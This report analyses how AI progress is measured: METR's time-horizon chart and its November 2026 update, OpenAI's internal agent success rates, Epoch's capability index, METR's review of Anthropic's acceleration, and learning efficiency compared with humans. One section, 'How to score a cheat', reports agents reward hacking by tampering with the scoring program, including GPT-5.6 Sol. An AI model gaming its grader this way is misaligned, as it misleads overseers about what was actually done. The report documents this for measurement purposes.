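The measured doubling time could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this. Those people would finish faster, making the tasks look shorter than they are. Because the newest models are the ones solving these tasks, their horizons would be too short, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Errors in the estimated times for long tasks could bias the result in either direction.

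Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative, and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR's own researchers had already listed several ways the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every result, the agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely short, and few mistakes have serious consequences. These objections weaken any conclusion about jobs more than they weaken the finding that newer models complete longer tasks of this kind, as long as METR tests old and new models in the same way.

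### How to score a cheat

An agent can pass a task without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

The choice of how to count cheating can change the horizon a lot. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in two of its six runs on a task, fails in two and cheats in two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success and 50% if the cheating runs are left out. When the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, differences of this size move the horizon by hours or days.

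METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating. METR did not regard these figures as robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress would.

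An agent that cheats has not done the task, so a customer who needs the work would want the attempt counted as a failure. But the model might also have been able to do the work without cheating, in which case counting the attempt as a failure understates what it can do. Using tasks that are harder to cheat on would help settle this, but adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't.

### The update of November 2026

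On 20 November 2026, METR published new evidence on how well publicly available models can do AI research and development. In the title of the report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. It also introduces a capability index, MCI, with its own statistical model.

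The time horizon now doubles about every 110 days, so it grows tenfold a year. That rate falls between the ones estimated in January for models released since 2023 and since 2024. The extra tasks confirm that growth has been faster than the 196-day trend, but they don't support the fastest rate estimated from the old data.

Results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

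AI models made some progress on designing tests. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design can evidently clear this bar without being useful to METR's staff. Two verbal grades can't be turned into a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

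A likely reason for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, since nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Developers can therefore train most easily for the same tasks that METR can score automatically, so progress on those tasks probably overstates progress elsewhere. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tasks, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended work didn't surprise him.

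### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post of 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents complete without human help the tasks that the company's own researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain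 serious mistakes.

Part of the improvement may come from something other than better models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned what agents are good at and chose tasks accordingly, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If they handed over harder tasks of the same length, the success rate would rise less than it should for the models' actual improvement.

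In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), the first post under that title, that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents were still failing, or needing help, on about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that researchers gave them. This is compatible with the announcement, because an intern in this sense may need help and gets only well-defined tasks.

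### Naam's case against the chart

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues, from company data of this kind, that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. Naam estimates the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

For comparison, Naam estimates the 80% horizons that METR's method would give for current models. He extrapolates from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. His estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times its internal figure, and six hours for Google, which is 41 times its internal figure. Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation. METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for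 Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, although OpenAI's researchers were using newer models in October.

METR had warned against treating its task times as ordinary working hours. The people it times are new to each task, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the project may be much faster, by as much as ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. A task that METR lists at two and a half hours could then take an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes. Dividing Naam's gaps by ten still leaves factors of 3.3 and 4.1.

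Messier work and stricter judges could account for the rest. In another METR experiment, reported in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four developers who maintain well-known software projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also approved only 68% of the human-written code that the projects had already accepted, and METR adjusted its results for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when the code was graded automatically and about 8 minutes when the maintainers reviewed it, a sixfold difference. Combined with a tenfold difference in speed, this would be more than enough to produce Naam's gaps, although the two effects may overlap and ten is the top of the range for expert speed.

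Naam is therefore right that an AI system with an 80% horizon of several hours can't necessarily do several hours of a researcher's work. But a constant gap would matter little for the rate of progress. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at 3.6 months each. His more serious criticism is that the gap is widening, because between June and October OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend.

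OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. For each month, a curve of the type METR uses can be drawn through two points, with the two-to-four-hour tasks placed at 2.8 hours and the four-to-eight-hour tasks at 5.7 hours, the geometric mean of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

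At the 50% level, the horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. At the 80% level, it hardly grew. The curve flattened, which means that agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail but only slightly more dependable on short ones. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points per month, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the October value is close to Naam's. The result suggests that both sides can be right, since progress looks fast to someone who can check an agent's work and discard half of it but slow to someone who needs it to be right four times out of five.

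In METR's own series, by contrast, the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. Real research tasks may differ in ways that length doesn't capture, such as how clearly the researcher stated the goal. On some well-specified projects, agents have done better than their measured horizons suggest. By early 2026 they had written an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler, projects that would have taken people weeks or months.

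### Whether an older technology has such a series

The Indian Express compares METR's chart to Moore's law because each became the symbol of a boom. But Moore's law counts components on a chip, while METR's chart shows the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI system can complete with a 50% chance of success. That measure would not be meaningful for most earlier machines. A solar panel doesn't perform tasks, and a power loom that ruined half its cloth would have been considered defective.

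Among earlier technologies, computing comes closest to having a comparable measure. Nordhaus's cost series begins with clerks who calculated by hand, so it also uses human work as its yardstick, but it tracks the cost of a fixed amount of calculation, not the length of a task. One could construct time horizons for early computers, which could carry out, almost without error, chains of arithmetic that would have taken a clerk weeks. Because each step depended on the one before, such a chain would count as a single long task even under METR's rule. On a suite made up only of arithmetic, computers would have had a horizon of weeks many decades ago, and it would have grown with every faster machine, but the same computers would have scored zero on METR's suite.

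The growth rate of time horizons applies only to the set of tasks used to measure it, and no earlier technology has a record on a set as varied as METR's. Even for today's models, the horizon depends on the field. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

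## Combined capability scores and the evidence of acceleration

A time horizon depends on one organisation's set of tasks, and a single benchmark usually stops distinguishing between the best models within a few years. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index covers models from before GPT-4 to the frontier models of late 2026, a long enough period to check whether AI progress has sped up.

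### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind the index. (The 6-fold estimate of algorithmic progress comes from the same work.) They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. Their formula gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

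score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are similarly hard, because a slightly better model then gets many more of them right. A program searches for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (α) that best reproduce the known scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume any trend over time.

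Here is an invented example with three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 4 |

The formula can be rearranged to ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D), with α equal to 1 in this example. Only the difference between C and D matters, so the easy test's difficulty can be set at 0. Model A scored 50% on that test, so its capability is also 0. Model B scored 88%, which makes the left side about 2, so its capability is 2. On the hard test, B's 12% gives about −2, so that test's difficulty is 4. Model C scored 50% there, so its capability is also 4. Models A and C never took the same test, but they can be compared because B took both. The formula predicts that A would score about 2% on the hard test.

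The result depends on the slopes. If the hard test had a slope of 2, its difficulty would be 3 and so would C's capability. The step from B to C would be half as large as the step from A to B, and the same scores would show progress slowing. One linking model isn't enough to estimate the slope, so the method needs many models that took the same tests. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

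On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini is about halfway between the other two. The ECI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

A single number hides differences in what models do well. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, since a benchmark split into two similar halves would count twice.

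### The frontier since GPT-4

Epoch AI gives the following scores in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The last column is calculated from them.

| Model | Date | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

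Progress seems to get faster with every row partly because of the choice of these four models. The first interval averages a slow period and a fast one. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, scored only 0.17 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, and o1 added another 0.51 in the next seven months.

Epoch AI fitted a trend to all the record-setting models, using data up to December 2025, and found growth of about 15 points a year after April 2024, some 90% faster than before. A later estimate of the same kind, with data up to the start of September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. So growth in the top scores sped up in 2024 and has stayed at about the same pace since.

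Ho and colleagues found the 2024 break by fitting a line that can bend once. The line fit best with the bend in April 2024, and its slope after that was 1.95 times the slope before. This is weak evidence on its own, because when they ran the same procedure on simulated data in which progress never changed pace, they still detected an acceleration 38% of the time.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides a better test, using four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a particular date. It then tested the curves' forecasts for the next six months by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done with their cost formulas.

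On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others, rather than from a single straight line. Reasoning models were better from the start and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves gave forecasts that were nearly as good, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact growth rate.

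WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line giving the best forecasts. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained them for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

The three positive results are less independent than they seem, because some mathematics benchmarks count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. Also, when Epoch AI separated reasoning models from other models in 2026, it already knew that reasoning models had done well. But some of the curves that did nearly as well don't use that distinction, so the acceleration doesn't depend on it. More importantly, as Epoch AI itself points out, all three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, so progress on work that is harder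 to check may not have sped up as much.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence for a second acceleration, starting in late 2025, comes mostly from one company. On 5 November 2026 METR published an investigation of how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much AI contributes to the improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

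METR could also see scores for models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR similarly thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

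The confidence interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and the low end of that range would mean hardly any acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the faster progress. Anthropic's models may well have kept getting better because of larger training runs, and METR doesn't rule that out.

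Ho and colleagues' figures show roughly how much causes other than compute would have to contribute. On their scale, the capability of frontier models grew by 0.55 units a year. Their central estimate is that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units even with fixed compute, which leaves 0.25 for compute. If compute still adds 0.25 but total growth is 1.9 times as fast, or 1.05 units a year, everything else has to add 0.8 units, 2.7 times as much as before. Their estimate for algorithms ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 units, so that factor could be anywhere from 2 to 6. These figures describe the frontier in general, and Anthropic's own split may be different.

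### What Anthropic kept back

Outsiders can check little of this and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team about the evidence.

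Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defends the redactions in a statement that appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster. He writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis within weeks.

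Anthropic had given a lower figure in August. Its public risk report, as Benzinga (2026) summarised it, described research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as without it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. "Not yet twice as fast" is true of 1.97, but most readers would probably imagine a much lower number.

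METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani for the Associated Press. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

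It is unclear whether a high or a low figure would suit Anthropic better. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down, and a high figure makes his own company look partly responsible for the fast pace.

### A single jump or a faster pace

Alternatively, Anthropic may have made one unusually large step and then returned to its earlier pace. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses this possibility for Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model whose time horizon was too long for METR to measure. The model may have been larger than Anthropic's earlier ones and trained with more compute than the trend would suggest. If so, progress could slow again in later models once compute returned to trend. Anthropic may also tune its models to its own internal benchmarks,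 which would inflate their scores.

Over one year, a one-time jump in a capability index can look the same as a faster pace of growth. Suppose an index used to rise 10 points a year. If it jumps 9 points in the spring and otherwise rises at the old pace, it gains 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual gain, but only 10 the next year. If the pace itself has changed, it gains 19 points again the next year. Telling the two apart requires scores from models released after the jump.

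The unreleased models are useful here because they finished training after Mythos Preview came out. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump fits the public models but no longer fits once the internal ones are included. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. METR's finding on compute is also evidence against the idea that one very large training run produced the whole effect. However, there are only a handful of these unreleased models, all from a period of a few months, and outsiders can't test them.

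Public models from all developers show no clear second acceleration. Epoch AI measured growth of 14 points a year up to September 2026, which is no higher than its earlier estimate. METR also found slower growth in the time horizon of public models in its November update than in its fastest estimate from January. The speed-up is either mostly in models that the public can't use yet or mostly at Anthropic.

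### Catching up with rivals

A company that has fallen behind can speed up its own progress by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, even if the frontier isn't speeding up. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration was 1.4-fold instead of 1.9-fold when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

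Ho and colleagues' capability scores suggest that Anthropic had fallen behind OpenAI by May 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 1.81, slightly above the 1.77 of GPT-4o, released a month earlier. Claude Opus 4, released eleven months later, scored 2.26, a gain of 0.45. OpenAI gained 0.74 in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3.

If Anthropic had then sped up 1.9-fold, it would have gained 0.86 in eleven months, only about 16% more than OpenAI gained in 2024 and 2025. This comparison is rough because it rests on two pairs of models, applies a ratio from one index to another, and uses a score for Claude Opus 4 from a test that limited how long the model could reason. But it shows how much a slow starting period can raise the ratio. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

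Catching up can't explain all of the improvement, because it ends when a company draws level with its competitors. Mythos Preview was already among the best models in spring 2026, and METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic's models kept improving quickly after that. Catching up therefore explains the first six months after October 2025 better than the next six.

Revenue figures show a similar effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster, even if neither company speeds up. Todd thinks it would count as an acceleration for AI as a whole if Anthropic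 kept growing 10-fold a year after becoming the larger part of the total.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI use causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it stresses that the number is very uncertain. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant and rarely makes important contributions entirely on its own.

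If Anthropic improves its models at 1.9 times the old pace, the acceleration is 0.9 times the old pace. AI's additional help accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72. Without that help, Anthropic would be improving at 1.18 times the old pace, so the help makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. The full effect of AI is somewhat larger, because AI already helped a little in the earlier period. METR's "twice as fast" is relative to Anthropic's own past, while Anthropic's "not yet twice as fast" is relative to the same research done without AI.

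Employees give much higher numbers. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between its current situation and one without AI in which every technical employee did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour.

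The amount of code can at least be counted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies that a researcher's effective output more than doubled, though some of his colleagues disagree.

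A simple version of this kind of argument uses the type of formula Douglas and Verstyuk applied to AI research. Suppose research output depends on code with an exponent of one third and on everything else with an exponent of two thirds. If the amount of code grows 8-fold and nothing else changes, output grows 8^(1/3) = 2-fold. But this assumes each line of code is as useful as before. If AI needs twice as many lines to do the same thing, the effective increase in code is only 4-fold, and output grows about 1.6-fold.

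In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI made them 3 times as fast at the median, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4- to 2-fold. Looking back, they put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them.

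These answers are close to the factor of 1.6 that follows from METR's guess, but they are all opinions. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic earlier in the year for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The sample was small, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

AI's help also costs money. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. That would be $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's actual costs are probably lower, but the speed-up still comes partly from spending much more on each researcher. AI and larger inputs are therefore overlapping explanations for the acceleration, because the computing power that runs the agents is itself an input. If spending on agents stopped growing, some of the acceleration might stop too, unless the agents kept getting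 better or cheaper.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

### Faster than before, or faster than other technologies

None of this shows that AI is improving faster than other technologies. The factor of 1.9 compares Anthropic's progress with its own earlier progress, and a point on AECI can't be converted into dollars per genome or per watt. AI could also slow down and still improve faster than other technologies. For example, the price of a given AI score still falls faster after two years than the cost of genome sequencing did in its best six years.

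AI has not sped up more sharply than every earlier technology. On a logarithmic scale, the cost of sequencing a genome fell about three times as fast between 2007 and 2013 as it had before. The faster decline did not last, but it was a larger acceleration than METR's central estimate for Anthropic and at least as large as the one Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

The AI acceleration of 2024 resembles the switch to second-generation DNA sequencing machines, because it coincided with a new kind of technology, reasoning models, and progress then continued at a fairly steady pace. If AI now speeds up its own development, the pace could keep rising with each new model, an effect that new sequencing machines could not have. The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development so far covers about one year at one company.

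## Learning a new skill: machines compared with people

Almost no earlier technology learns from experience, so testing the literal claim that AI learns faster means comparing AI with people and older learning programs. The answer depends on whether one counts hours, amount of experience, or energy and money.

### Four hours or 19 million games

The chess results of DeepMind's program AlphaZero show how far these measures can diverge. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It searched ahead before each move, and training adjusted its parameters to better predict the winner and the moves the search favoured. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours. The full nine-hour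 run took 44 million games. The first four hours covered three-sevenths of the training steps, so they took about 19 million games.

The table compares this with an imaginary person who plays ten half-hour games a day for 20 years. It assumes 40 watts for each of the 5,000 chips that generated AlphaZero's games and 20 watts for a brain.

| Measure | AlphaZero, until it overtook Stockfish | Person |
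|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 hours | 20 years |
| Games | 19 million | 73,000 |
| Energy | 800 kWh (chips only) | 730 kWh (brain, while playing) |

AlphaZero learned in far less time than a person but needed about 260 times as many games. The energy figures are close, but they count only part of the energy used by the computers and by the person. The comparison is also unfair to AlphaZero in one respect, because it was measured against Stockfish, which already played better than any human. But AlphaZero played 73,000 games in its first minute of training alone, when it was still a terrible player.

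AlphaZero learned chess quickly because it ran on many chips at once. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. In the 1990s, IBM's TD-Gammon played about 1.5 million games of backgammon against itself and became nearly as good as the best players. Backgammon and chess are too different for a strict comparison, but AlphaZero clearly isn't famous for learning from less experience.

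Video games give a better idea of whether learning programs have come to need less practice. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN program learned Atari games from about 38 days of play per game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) presented a program that reached similar results with two hours of play, about 500 times less. That is an average 2.8-fold improvement in sample efficiency each year over six years. DeepMind's human tester had also practised each game for roughly two hours, and the newer program's median score was slightly above the human one. By this measure, machines caught up with people on these games in 2021. But the rate is based on only two programs and one family of games, and the second program did far more computing for each moment of play.

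### What a child hears and what a model reads

Language models learn from many more words than people do. A 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to an estimate by the organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on little text. GPT-3's training text was about 3,700 times as long, and Llama 4 Behemoth's was 300,000 times as long. The ratio keeps rising because developers keep enlarging their datasets.

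The large models also learned law, medicine and dozens of languages, so the 300,000-fold difference in text doesn't show how much more a model needs to learn what a 13-year-old knows. Measuring sample efficiency requires holding either the skill or the experience fixed. BabyLM fixes the experience, at 100 million words in its main track. Many of its tests present two sentences that differ by one grammatical error, and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

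*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning models did better on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best entry was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words, and that entries trained with more computing power tended to score higher. Many entrants had made up for the limited text by training on it repeatedly, which a child can't do with a conversation. For the 2025 round, the organisers limited models to ten passes through the text.

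A small language model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears by age 13. But a 13-year-old has learned more than grammar, and these models cannot hold a conversation nearly as well as a teenager can.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. They used 200 million tokens, not much more than a child hears. The two most helpful changes were a penalty on large parameter values 30 times stronger than usual, which keeps a model from memorising text it is trained on repeatedly, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. Combined with larger models and more passes through the text, these changes achieved a result for which their standard method would need 5.17 times as much text. That is a large gain for one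 piece of research, but it is small compared with the gap between models and people, which is a factor of thousands.

One objection to comparing word counts is that children also see, touch and move. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is roughly the size of the text used to train the largest language models. However, most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment earlier, so bytes of vision and bytes of text aren't equally informative. Blind children also learn to talk well, which suggests that sight isn't the main reason children need so few words.

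A second objection is that children start with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts with random numbers. Pretraining would then stand in for evolution as well as childhood. A riding instructor gave an example in a comment on a post by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. To turn a motorcycle right, the rider first has to push the handlebars slightly to the left. Nobody teaches beginners this, and most don't believe it when told, but they do it as soon as they look where they want to go. They may be connecting old circuits for balance to a new machine. Another commenter instead attributed such speed to transfer, since someone learning a thousandth task can use what they learned from the other 999. Old skills can also interfere with new ones, as they did for a man who needed eight months to learn to ride a bicycle with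 reversed steering.

Evolution can't have supplied everything that pretraining does, because the genome is too small. The human genome's three billion bases, at two bits each, hold 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The parameters of Llama 3.1-405B take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much. Children may have inherited excellent ways of learning, but they have to learn the vocabulary of English from the words they hear.

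### Learning an unfamiliar game

A more even comparison is between an adult and a model that has finished training, each learning something new to both. François Chollet, an AI researcher, laid the groundwork for this in 2019 with *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out much of his mathematics, each task counts towards a learner's intelligence in proportion to

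(skill reached × difficulty of generalization) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is high when a task differs greatly from anything the learner has practised. Chollet divides by the learner's knowledge and experience because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough practice data. AlphaZero plays chess at a superhuman level, but the denominator includes the 44 million games it trained on.

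Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests around this idea. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its first interactive test, a set of small games that nobody has seen before. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so they have to discover both the rules and the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

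Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games because every game met this standard, not because a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

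The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If h is the number that a fairly efficient human needed on a level and a is the number the AI used, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so finishing only the first three gives at most 6/15, or 40%. An AI could also get 40% by finishing all five levels with 1.58 times as many actions as the human. The score alone doesn't reveal which of these happened.

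These are the best official scores on the 55 games that the Foundation keeps for testing commercial models, together with GPT-5.6 Sol's for comparison.

| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
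| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's settings | 99.9% |

The best score on the standard harness rose 125-fold from March to September. Learning efficiency did not rise by the same factor, because squaring exaggerates the change and unfinished levels earn no credit.

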